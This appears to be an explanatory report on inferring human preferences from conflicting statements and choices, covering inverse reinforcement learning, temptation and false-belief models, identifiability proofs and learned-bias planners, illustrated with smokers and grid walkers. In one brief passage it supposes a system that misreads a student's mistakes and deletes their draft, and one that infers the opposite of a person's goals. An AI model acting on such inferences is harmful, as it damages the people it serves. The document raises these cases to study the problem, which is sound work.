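# Learning preferences when what people say and what they do conflict

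## What are stated and revealed preferences, and why do they conflict?

Preference learning is the attempt to work out from evidence what people value. Economists do it to forecast demand or judge a policy, and engineers do it so that a recommender system or AI assistant will act as its user would want. The evidence is mostly what people say and what they do, and the two often disagree. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette.

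A system with a full record of what this smoker says and does could still interpret it in two ways. The person may value smoking and not mean the talk of quitting, or may value being rid of cigarettes, in which case each one smoked is a mistake. Both interpretations predict another cigarette tomorrow, and Evans and colleagues point out that a model can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. The difference matters once the system has to act for the smoker, for example by deciding whether to put cigarettes on the shopping list.

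Such smokers are common. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About 53% had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. In a 2014 survey reported in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017), 71.5% of smokers said they would not start if they had it to do over again, though this is regret about starting, not about each cigarette. The wish to quit also varies in strength. Among the 7,044 daily smokers in Australia, Canada, England and the United States covered by *Associations of Cannabis Use, High-Risk Alcohol Use, and Depressive Symptomology*, only 33.1% wanted to quit "a lot". A system that treated every "I want to quit" as a strong wish would probably overestimate how much many smokers want to quit.

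### Statements and choices

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey answer, an instruction, a rating or a written description. A revealed preference is what an observer infers the person wants from what they choose or do, assuming their choices serve that preference. If a smoker says they want to quit but keeps smoking, their stated preference is to quit and their revealed preference is to smoke.

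The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. Earlier economists had explained decisions by the pursuit of pleasure, which nobody could measure. In 1938, Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from the theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006).

For that to work, a person's choices have to be consistent. Economists require them to satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a person chooses X when Y is available, they must never choose Y without also choosing X from a set that contains both. In symbols, let C(A) be the set of options the person chooses from a set A. If X and Y are both in A and X is in C(A), then for any set B that contains X and has Y in C(B), X is also in C(B).

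Sensible people break this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a guest who would stay for tea at a friend's house rather than go home, but who leaves if the friend offers tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what the guest knows about the evening.

The axiom does not help much with the smoker either. Someone who smokes at every opportunity satisfies it, so consistent choices don't necessarily serve the person making them. Someone who stops for three days and then relapses has chosen differently from the same two options. Under the theory, that is either inconsistency or indifference between smoking and not smoking, and neither describes a person struggling to quit well.

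Most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's position. One objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. For example, what a student's choice of degree reveals depends on what the student thinks the degree will lead to. Theorists also disagree about how to treat what people say they prefer. On a strictly behavioural view, an answer to "what do you prefer?" is just another piece of behaviour, like a purchase, so those who hold this view have no special reason to listen to the smoker's regret. Other theorists treat the answer as a report from the only person with direct access to their own mind.

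### From behaviour to a reward function

To make preferences computable, researchers represent what a person values by a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes or actions that economists call utility. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation, such as smoking after meals but never in the car. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal.

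Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so a common approach is to spread probability over them with Bayes' rule:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) · P(R)

Here P(R) is how plausible the reward function R was before anyone observed the person, and P(actions | R) is how probable the observed behaviour would be if R were what the person valued. Most of the difficulty is in specifying P(actions | R), which requires an error model, an account of how signals depart from what the person values.

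The usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with random slips:

P(a) ∝ exp(α·EU(a))

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, meaning its average reward over its possible outcomes, and α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0, every action is equally probable, so behaviour carries no information about value. As α goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. If abstaining is worth one unit more than smoking, the person smokes on about 27% of occasions when α = 1 and about 5% when α = 3.

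In a noisily rational model with α ≥ 0, a person is never more likely to choose the worse of two options. If someone smokes on 95 occasions out of 100, the model therefore implies that smoking is worth more to them than not smoking.

Researchers have applied the same formula, which treats a signal as value plus random error, to statements. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists extensions to direct comparisons between options, explicitly stated reward functions and language.

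### Where the conflict comes from

Sometimes the choice is the poor guide. A person may act on a false belief: in one of the cases that Evans and colleagues model, a walker sets out for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed, and ends up eating at a vegetarian cafe further along. An observer who assumed that the walker knew about the closure would infer a taste for vegetarian food. Smokers have their own version, since Nayak and colleagues cite research finding that smokers underestimate their personal risk. (A false belief can spoil the statement too. The same smoker might say, quite sincerely, that the habit is worth it.)

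Temptation also makes choices misleading. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may be giving the guest more of something they wanted to stop eating. A common formal model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's appeal rises steeply as it gets closer in time.

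Random slips can also distort either signal. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when it involved more trade-offs. Some of these changes presumably came from fatigue or inattention rather than from people's views about who should get the kidney.

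In other cases the statement is at fault, because people may be unable to put a preference into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if it had come to mind. In the paper's experiment, 267 subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent to choose for them in similar problems. An agent given only the past choices predicted 74% of the subjects' new choices, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

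The gap is small, and for about a quarter of subjects the instructions did better. But it does seem to come from how subjects wrote their instructions, since instructions written by an AI predicted choices about as well as the choice data did. The experiment cannot show whether a choice was a mistake, because Ellis and Huang scored both agents against the subjects' own later choices. An agent that kept buying cigarettes for the smoker would get a perfect score under this method.

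People also adjust their answers to look good. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) note in *Alignment Revisited* that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses. A patient who tells a doctor "yes, I'd like to quit" may mostly want the doctor's approval.

People also often face no consequences for their answers. Someone who tells a surveyor that they would pay $100 to protect a wetland they will never visit does not expect a bill. Economists call the resulting distortion hypothetical bias. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) describes how economists long treated it as grounds for rejecting stated preferences, except when valuing things like natural and cultural resources, where there may be no purchase to observe. That now looks too harsh, because the same work cites studies in which carefully designed questions predicted real choices, although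 worries about systematic bias remain.

When someone really changes their mind, conflicting signals can both be accurate for the time they were given. A participant in a kidney study might favour one rule on Monday and, after thinking about it, a more equitable one on Friday. A smoker may have enjoyed the habit at 25 and sincerely want to be rid of it at 50, and a system that averages the two preferences will match the person at neither age. But a change of mind is hard to tell apart from a slip. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and agreement between those models fell as the time between sessions grew. For some participants the later models used fewer features of the patients, while for others the shifts looked random. A record of choices is not enough on its own to determine which changes an AI system ought to follow.

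*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns training AI models on human feedback, draws on psychological evidence that people often have no existing preference and form one only when asked. A person may pick A over B in a direct choice yet rate B higher. Neither response is obviously a mistake, since both may rest on considerations the person cares about.

### Noise and systematic bias

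The most important property of an error, for a learning system, is whether it recurs in the same direction. Suppose someone prefers tea but picks coffee by accident one time in five, with each slip independent of the others. An observer who infers the preference from the majority of five choices will be wrong about 6% of the time. With 25 choices, the observer will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Random errors average out, so collecting more data corrects for them.

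A systematic bias is a departure from rational choice that recurs in the same direction, so more data does not average it out. Suppose a system starts with odds of 99 to 1, based on what the smoker says, that abstaining is better than smoking by one unit rather than worse by one unit. If the system assumes noisy rationality with α = 1, each cigarette is about 2.7 times as probable if smoking is the better option. Five cigarettes in a row are enough to reverse the initial odds. After ten, which a pack-a-day smoker gets through in half a day, the odds are more than 200 to 1 in favour of smoking. If the cause is temptation, another month of observation will raise the odds on the wrong answer further.

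Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give a milder case. A person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is better. A standard noisily rational model that already knows the reward function treats each day's choice as independent, so it confidently predicts route B on day five. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies, so that earlier choices are evidence about later ones, and their model predicts route A. This improves prediction, but the model can treat route A as suboptimal only because they supplied the reward function in advance. A system that was still learning what the walker values might reasonably have concluded that the walker likes route A.

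The natural fix is to include the bias in the error model. If the model has a term for temptation, daily smoking is compatible with wanting to quit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any list of known biases may leave out important ones. More fundamentally, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's errors from their values, even with a preference for simpler explanations. The modeller therefore has to add further assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that a person has an impulsive self and a long-run self, and that the long-run self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Most people would probably agree with them about the chips and the smoker, but that judgement doesn't follow from the behaviour, so the modeller still has to justify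 treating one signal as the error.

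## How can a model infer the preferences of someone who is misinformed or gives in to temptation?

Evans and colleagues include two sources of systematic bias, false beliefs and temptation, in their error model. They do not specify in advance which of these affects a given person. Their system infers the person's beliefs, biases and preferences together from the same few actions.

### A model of a person who errs

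Evans and colleagues describe a person by five components:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

Here p(s) is what the person believes about the state of the world, for instance that the noodle shop is probably open. U is the reward function, the only component that represents what the person values. Y is the person's type, which specifies whether they discount the future and, if so, whether they foresee their own temptations. The discount rate k sets how steeply a reward loses its appeal with delay, and α is the noise parameter of the softmax formula.

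The model represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1+kd). With k = 1 and delays measured in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both sums are 30 days further away, the person prefers the $110, which is worth 3.44 against 3.23 for the $100. But on day 30 the $100 is available immediately, so the person takes it, despite having learned nothing new. In a talk on the paper, Evans and colleagues gave the example of someone who wants at night to get up early but wants in the morning to sleep in.

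Impatience alone does not produce this reversal. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward at delay d by γ^d for some fixed γ, so an extra day's wait reduces the reward's value by the same fraction whether it falls tomorrow or next month. Someone who would wait the extra day next month would therefore also wait today.

Two equations turn this into a model of behaviour:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a, d))

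EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

C is the probability of choosing action a in situation s. EU is the expected discounted reward of that action, evaluated d steps beforehand, and d is 0 when the person is acting. s′ is the situation that follows, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there.

The two tempted types differ only in how they predict a′. A Naive person predicts it from C(s′, d + 1), assuming that their later self will weigh the options from today's distance. A Sophisticated person predicts it from C(s′, 0), which is how they will actually choose when they get there. So although both feel the same temptation, only the Sophisticated person predicts their own future choices correctly.

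To account for false beliefs, the model also assumes that the person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world, updates them by Bayes' rule after each observation, and plans by averaging over them. For example, someone who wrongly thinks the noodle shop is probably open may walk there, then go elsewhere after finding it locked.

### The walk to the cafe

Evans and colleagues model people who are misinformed or give in to temptation on a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each shop or cafe gives one reward on arrival and another one step later, so an option can be tempting because its pleasure comes first.

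Some made-up numbers show how this works. With k = 1, let a donut give 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, and let the cafe give 4 and then 8. Undiscounted, the donut is worth 4 and the cafe 12. The donut shop is three steps from the start, on the direct route to the cafe, which is six steps away. From the start the donut is worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 and the cafe 4/7 + 8/8 = 1.57, so the walker sets out for the cafe. The values then change along the way:

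| Steps left to the donut shop | Donut | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 7.00 | 2.60 |

After one step the donut is very slightly ahead, and at the shop door it leads by 7 to 2.6. A Naive walker, whom Evans and colleagues call Alice, sets out for the cafe but ends up eating a donut. An exponential discounter with the same rewards could not do this, because whichever option was ahead at the start would still be ahead at the door.

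Beth is Sophisticated. She can tell that she will end up with a donut if she takes the direct route, so she values that route at 1.3 from the start. If a back street that avoids the shop reaches the cafe in seven steps, it is worth 4/8 + 8/9 = 1.39, and she takes it. If the back street takes eight steps, it is worth only 1.24, so she takes the direct route and gets the donut. An observer who knew nothing about temptation would find Beth's detour puzzling, because it seems to waste a step.

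Alice and Beth say nothing, but their behaviour is something like a statement. Alice's first steps towards the cafe show an intention, much as a smoker's "I want to quit" does, and Beth's detour resembles a smoker's refusal to keep cigarettes in the house. The model can treat Alice's donut as the mistake and her setting out for the cafe as the better guide to what she values because it defines value as undiscounted U and puts the discount rate k in the error model. That is a normative assumption. If a walker maintained, on calm reflection, that pleasure now matters more than discomfort later, the model would assign them a high k and so treat their view as an error.

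### From a path to a preference

The system uses Bayes' rule to infer all of θ from the person's observed actions, not only the reward function. It computes how probable those actions would be under every combination of beliefs, rewards, type, discount rate and noise.

Evans and colleagues gave each component a uniform prior over a bounded range, divided the continuous components into a grid, and used a program to enumerate the combinations. The resulting joint distribution shows how probable each explanation is and which explanations tend to occur together.

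Alice's path is a good test because the map has a second, identical branch of the donut shop slightly nearer to her starting point. Someone who had wanted a donut all along would have gone there. If Alice knows the map, the two main explanations are that her choices were very noisy or that she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the cafe enough to set out towards it, but not so much that she could walk past the donuts.

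In the made-up example, the cafe's later reward was 8. With everything else fixed, these limits are about 5.8 and 30, and any reward between them produces the same path. Below 5.8 she would never have set out for the cafe, and above 30 she would have resisted temptation at the door. If the observer assumes she is Naive, they can therefore infer from one walk which place she prefers, but only roughly how strongly.

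It also says less than one might expect about whether she is Naive in the first place. Treat the walk as two choices, one at the start and one at the door, with α = 1 and a walker who ignores possible slips when planning. The Naive walker then produces Alice's path about 56% of the time. A walker with the same rewards who did not discount would stop for the donut about once in 3,000 visits to the door, so that explanation is finished. But a walker who chose at random would produce the path 25% of the time, which is only a little over two to one against. (On a real grid a random walker would have to get many more steps right by luck, so noise does worse there.)

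The closed noodle shop makes the walker's preferences even harder to infer, because the route past it to the cafe is also Beth's detour. If the walker knew the shop was closed, she probably preferred the cafe and was avoiding the donuts. If she did not know, she probably wanted noodles and went to the cafe as a fallback. In the inferred distribution, a strong belief that the shop is open therefore goes with a high reward for noodles. If the walker does not believe it is open, her path gives no information about how much she likes them.

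Ignorance could also explain Alice's path. She may have wanted a donut from the beginning and not known that the nearer donut branch was open. The same path suggests that she prefers the cafe if she gave in to temptation, but that she prefers donuts if she was misinformed. The observer therefore has to infer her preference and her bias together.

Observing more walks helps a model infer preferences if the walks differ. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who eats at a donut shop in two episodes out of three and takes Beth's roundabout route to the cafe in the other. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. Their model, which allows for time inconsistency, assigns probability 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, because going out of one's way to avoid a donut shop is a reason to discount one's visits to it. This probability is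 higher if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

### Do people reason the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human subjects in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen the walker go efficiently to the cafe in two earlier episodes. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, giving the highest ratings to yielding to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. They gave lower ratings to wanting variety and to simply liking donuts or long walks. The set-up ruled out false beliefs and made the walker's preference nearly obvious, so the result is evidence that people understand temptation as an explanation, but of little else.

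In the second experiment, subjects saw a single episode with no history, did not know what the walker knew, and wrote their own explanations. 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's, with the noodle shop now closed. Temptation did worse as an explanation than in the first experiment. People wrote it less often than explanations based on false beliefs or plain preferences, and the model also scored it lower.

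The model reaches this conclusion because even a Naive walker would take these paths only within a narrow range of rewards, so most of the probability it gives to "Naive" goes to walkers who would have done something else. The paths are less of a coincidence if the walker did not know about the nearer branch. Evans and colleagues found that the model and subjects agreed on the three highest-scoring properties in each case, but since there were only four properties, this means they agreed on which one scored lowest.

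In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits, and 54% inferred that the walker preferred the cafe, compared with the model's 59%. Evans and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±7 points, which includes an even split, so the data do not establish that most people would agree with the model's inference. If each subject gave one yes-or-no answer, the standard formula gives about ±14 points, which makes the evidence weaker still. The result does count against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, since under that rule nearly everyone should have said donuts.

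Evans and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that their benchmark is what onlookers think the walker prefers. The walker is a figure on a grid and has no welfare of its own to check against. They name finding an alternative to human inferences as a priority for later work. If onlookers and the model share a mistaken theory of temptation, the model will match the onlookers' judgments even though both are wrong.

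### What can an observer prove about a tempted person?

So far the data have been a handful of walks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied whether unlimited observations of such a person's behaviour would remove the remaining doubts, and found that they mostly would not.

Skalse and Abate begin from the fact that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to time inconsistency. With any other kind, the question of what would be best for a person has more than one answer. In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 and then 30 one step later, and going home gives 0. With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1, the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 in advance. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth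 −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than going home. A Naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A Sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who sticks to their initial preferences and so buys the membership and exercises.

Suppose the observer knows everything except the rewards: that the person is Naive, how they discount, how noisy their choices are, and the exact probability of each choice. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can still determine the reward function only up to a certain family of changes. In each situation, the observer learns how much better the person finds one action than another, including discounted later rewards, but not how much of that difference comes from immediate rewards and how much from later ones.

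Suppose the same Naive person in the gym example had different rewards. Owning a membership is a small pleasure worth +1, exercise is worth −1, and exercising brings no later benefit. Buying is still worth 1 in advance and exercise is still worth −1 at the door, so the two reward functions predict identical behaviour at every level of noise. But the first describes someone who wants to be fit and keeps failing at the door, while the second describes someone who likes having a membership card and has no reason to exercise. An assistant that made it harder to skip the gym would help the first person but annoy the second.

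In a Bayesian analysis, the odds between these two explanations stay at their prior value, however many years of visits the system observes. This is worse than Armstrong and Mindermann's result in one respect, because the observer here knows the person's biases exactly, whereas their proof concerns an observer who does not.

Skalse and Abate show that the problem in the gym example is general. Their result covers any true reward function and nearly any environment in which the person's actions affect what happens next. If the discounting the observer wants to apply differs from the person's own over the first step, another reward function fits the person's behaviour equally well but yields different behaviour under the new discounting. An observer therefore generally cannot tell from the smoker's behaviour what the smoker would do without the pull of the next cigarette. This problem does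 not arise in the same form for a noisily rational person who discounts exponentially. Many reward functions fit that person's behaviour too, but the same policy is best under all of them as long as neither the discounting nor the environment changes.

The theorems have two limitations that leave some hope of inferring preferences. First, they show that a rival reward function exists, but not that it is plausible, and a sensible prior might give little weight to a love of membership cards. Second, they concern behaviour in a single environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey comparing economists' and engineers' methods, cites a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. That proof assumes exponential discounting, but the idea also applies to the gym example.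 We could offer the person a class tomorrow that they cannot cancel. The class is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = +2 to someone who wants to be fit and −0.5 to the card collector, so only the first would accept.

### How assumptions can manufacture a bias

Economists encountered the same problem earlier. Rawat and Rust note that a record of choices would have to reveal a person's discount factor, rewards, and beliefs about what leads to what. By their count, a problem with three situations and four actions has 46 unknown numbers, but complete knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only nine numbers from which to infer them. They also point out that anyone can fit behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For a smoker, this means setting the reward for smoking solely by how often they smoke.

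Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, so they can use all the evidence to infer rewards. That assumption fails for the walker at the closed noodle shop. Evans and colleagues drop it, but this leaves them with a much wider range of possible explanations. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, warn of a similar failure in robotics, where a person who judges a robot's behaviour may have the wrong idea of what the robot can do. Sometimes an analyst can instead assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

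Assumptions about noise matter as much as assumptions about belief. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies people who must finish a task by a deadline, such as paying a parking fine within thirty days. The paper uses a simpler version of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of everything after the present by an extra factor β. A β of 1 means no temptation, and lower values mean stronger temptation.

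People may leave things to the last minute because of temptation or because tomorrow may be a more convenient day. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a person with β = 1 and a Sophisticated person with β = 0.8 face somewhat different day-to-day costs of paying. Their chances of paying on any given day, if they have not paid yet, never differ by more than half a percentage point. Heidhues and Strack also prove that whenever the chance of finishing rises or holds steady towards the deadline, any β can fit the pattern perfectly, given a suitable distribution of daily costs and benefits. This is true whether the person is Sophisticated or fully Naive.

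Any definite estimate of temptation from such data therefore comes from the assumed shape of the noise. Heidhues and Strack demonstrate this with a simulated person who has no present bias (β = 1) and whose payoffs follow a uniform distribution. They give the analyst the exact completion probabilities and the correct mean and spread of the payoffs, and vary only the assumed shape. The estimate of β is about 0.82 with a normal distribution, 0.76 with the logistic curve (which softmax also gives for a choice between two options), and 0.56 with an extreme-value distribution. All three estimates wrongly indicate a large present bias, and the fits were close enough that an analyst with ordinary data might well not notice anything wrong.

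None of this refutes the cafe example, where a detour carries information that a payment date does not. But the model of Evans and colleagues also assumes softmax noise, and its figure of 0.59 changed when they changed the prior probability of high noise. Heidhues and Strack find that richer data can help. If the analyst also learns each day what the person would pay to keep the option of waiting, twenty days of answers can give a precise estimate of β for a Sophisticated person, given an assumed long-run discount factor, but five days cannot.

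### People who plan badly

A person who is neither tempted nor misinformed may still make mistakes by not thinking far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of such people and a method, sequential inverse plan search, for inferring their goals from plans that fail or that they abandon halfway.

The modelled person has a goal and a limited budget for thinking. They look ahead through possible moves until the budget runs out, then head for the most promising position they have found. They plan again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. The budget is random, averaging 38 positions in the main tests, so the person sometimes plans well and sometimes ends up in a dead end. The look-ahead is also a little random, but the person carries out the resulting plan faithfully. The main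 difference from noisy rationality is that the randomness is in the planning rather than in each separate action.

The observer works backward from the person's actions to their likely goals. The method keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and extends each plan only as far as the observed actions require. It lowers the weight of hypotheses that fail to predict the next action. Occasionally, it drops the weakest hypotheses and tries new ones, including goals it had earlier discarded. This saves a great deal of computation because the observer doesn't have to solve the whole problem for every possible goal before the person acts.

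In one test, a figure walks through a maze to reach one of three gems, which are behind doors that each use up a key. It spends its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, without first collecting the two others it needs, and gets stuck. Sequential inverse plan search still infers that the figure wants the blue gem, because spending the key there makes sense as a short-sighted attempt to get it. A method that assumed people always reach their goals would have trouble inferring this, since the figure can no longer reach that gem.

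Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method with noisily rational inference on ten such walks, six of them inefficient or failed, and asked eight people to guess the goals as the walks unfolded. The method's guesses correlated with the average human guess at 0.89, and those of the noisily rational model at 0.51. Part of the difference came from backtracking. When a figure turned round to fetch a second key, people took this as evidence about its goal, whereas the noisily rational model treated it as a random error and still rated the wrong gem as more likely. This was a small pilot, and as with the donuts, the method was judged against onlookers' guesses.

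The larger tests used computer-generated walks with known goals, so the inferences could be checked. Three-quarters of the way through the maze walks, the method ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 33%, or chance, for the standard noisily rational method. This gap mostly reflects the difficulty of the computation, since the standard method never finished solving the maze. A version of the standard method that was given the walks in advance, and could therefore focus its computation on the relevant parts of the maze, reached 80%. In a small taxi problem that the standard method could solve, it was correct 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the new method. The new method did hold up in tests with five real people, with 79% correct in the maze and 73% in a word-building task.

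The model can treat wasted moves and dead ends as errors because it assumes that the person has one goal from a known list and keeps it throughout. That seems right for a person who fails at something they are trying to do, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to see failures and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired". A smoker's relapse after three days might be such a failure. But a smoker who relapses because the cigarette looked better at the time has, for that moment, changed goals, and the model cannot represent that change. Given Alice's path, it would most likely infer that she wanted a donut and had planned her route badly.

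Later work relaxed the assumption of a fixed list of goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a method that proposes goals based on what the person has done so far and then tests them. For example, when someone stacking lettered blocks puts an i on an n, "pink" becomes a possible goal. Later work has paid less attention to systematic bias. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers people's goals from written descriptions of a scene, returns to softmax choice and acknowledges that this covers only unsystematic errors.

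### People who are still learning

People may correct their false beliefs over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering a taste for thrillers. The early choices are a poor guide to what the viewer likes, so an observer who gave every choice equal weight would misjudge the viewer's preferences.

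How much the observer can recover depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose the observer can assume only that the viewer's average shortfall, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by guessing that it is whatever the viewer chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can be sure of recovering the rest of the reward function. If a viewer settles on thrillers and never watches anything else, the observer can't tell whether they would prefer a comedy to a western.

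The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps making softmax choices, based on estimates that approach the truth fast enough. By counting how often the viewer picks each genre, including the occasional comedy and the rarer western, the observer can recover the whole reward function, once the total of the rewards is fixed by convention. The noise in these choices helps, because a viewer who always picked their favourite genre would reveal only which one that was.

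In both cases the early choices are the errors, and discounting them assumes that people eventually learn what is good for them. That is often reasonable for films, but it fits the smoker badly. Smokers who underestimate their personal risk may go on doing so for decades, so a rule that relies on the most recent choice would treat their latest cigarette as evidence of what they really want.

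## Can a system learn a person's biases instead of being told them?

Evans and colleagues wrote temptation and false belief into their model by hand, so it could not discover any other bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimates how long writing takes. A system that could explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

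Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. The planner is the process, with all its biases, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour.

### How the method works

The set-up is π = D(w, R), where w is the task (for instance, a maze with its walls), R is the reward function, D is the planner and π is the resulting policy. The system observes w and π and has to infer both D and R. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means it cannot do this without further assumptions.

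Shah and colleagues first assume that a person uses the same planner in all sufficiently similar tasks. A bias that appears in one maze should then appear in the next, so the system can't explain each move with a different bias. This assumption is not enough, because someone who always does what is best under R behaves exactly like someone who always does what is worst under −R, in every maze. The system might therefore conclude that a person who wants R wants −R, and help bring about the outcomes they least want.

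To rule this out, Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions, one at a time. One is that the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and the other is that the person is close to optimal.

The planner is a neural network called a value iteration network. Ordinary value iteration begins with the reward on each square of a maze and repeatedly updates each square's value using its neighbours' values, so that value spreads outward from the goals. The network does a similar calculation ten times, but with adjustable weights that control how value spreads. Weights that make value fade quickly with distance, for example, might represent a short-sighted person.

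The network is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change to any of its numbers would affect the predicted policy. The program can therefore adjust the weights while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the weights fixed, until the predictions match the person's behaviour.

With known rewards, the system fits the network's weights on 7,000 mazes for which it has both the rewards and the person's policy. It then freezes the weights and infers the rewards in 1,000 other mazes. With the near-optimal start, it has 8,000 mazes but no rewards. It first simulates an optimal agent in 7,000 random mazes and trains the network to imitate that agent. It then uses the trained network to make an initial guess at the person's rewards, and adjusts the weights and rewards together.

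Each version defines error differently. With known rewards, an error is any departure from the best behaviour under the rewards the experimenter supplied, so somebody must already know what the person wants in those tasks. We might learn the smoker's biases from the way they play chess or plan a journey, but this would help only if they had the same biases about cigarettes. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The problem with the near-optimal start is that if someone smokes at every opportunity, the explanation closest to optimal behaviour is that they value smoking.

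### What the learned planners recovered

Shah and colleagues tested the method on twelve simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or a penalty on seven of the squares. Five of the people had a systematic bias, and a sixth was optimal. Of the biased ones, the Naive and Sophisticated people discounted hyperbolically, as in Evans and colleagues' model. A myopic one planned only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping sideways, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other six were versions of these six with softmax noise.

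For each one, Shah and colleagues inferred the rewards, planned optimally for those inferred rewards, and measured what share of the greatest possible true reward the plan collected. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisily rational | Learned, known rewards | Learned, near-optimal start | Exact rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
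| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the network only approximated planning, which reduced the reward it recovered. For the optimal person, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, about ten points more than either learned planner. Even for the Naive person, exact planning based on the false assumption that the person was rational did better than a network that had learned the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

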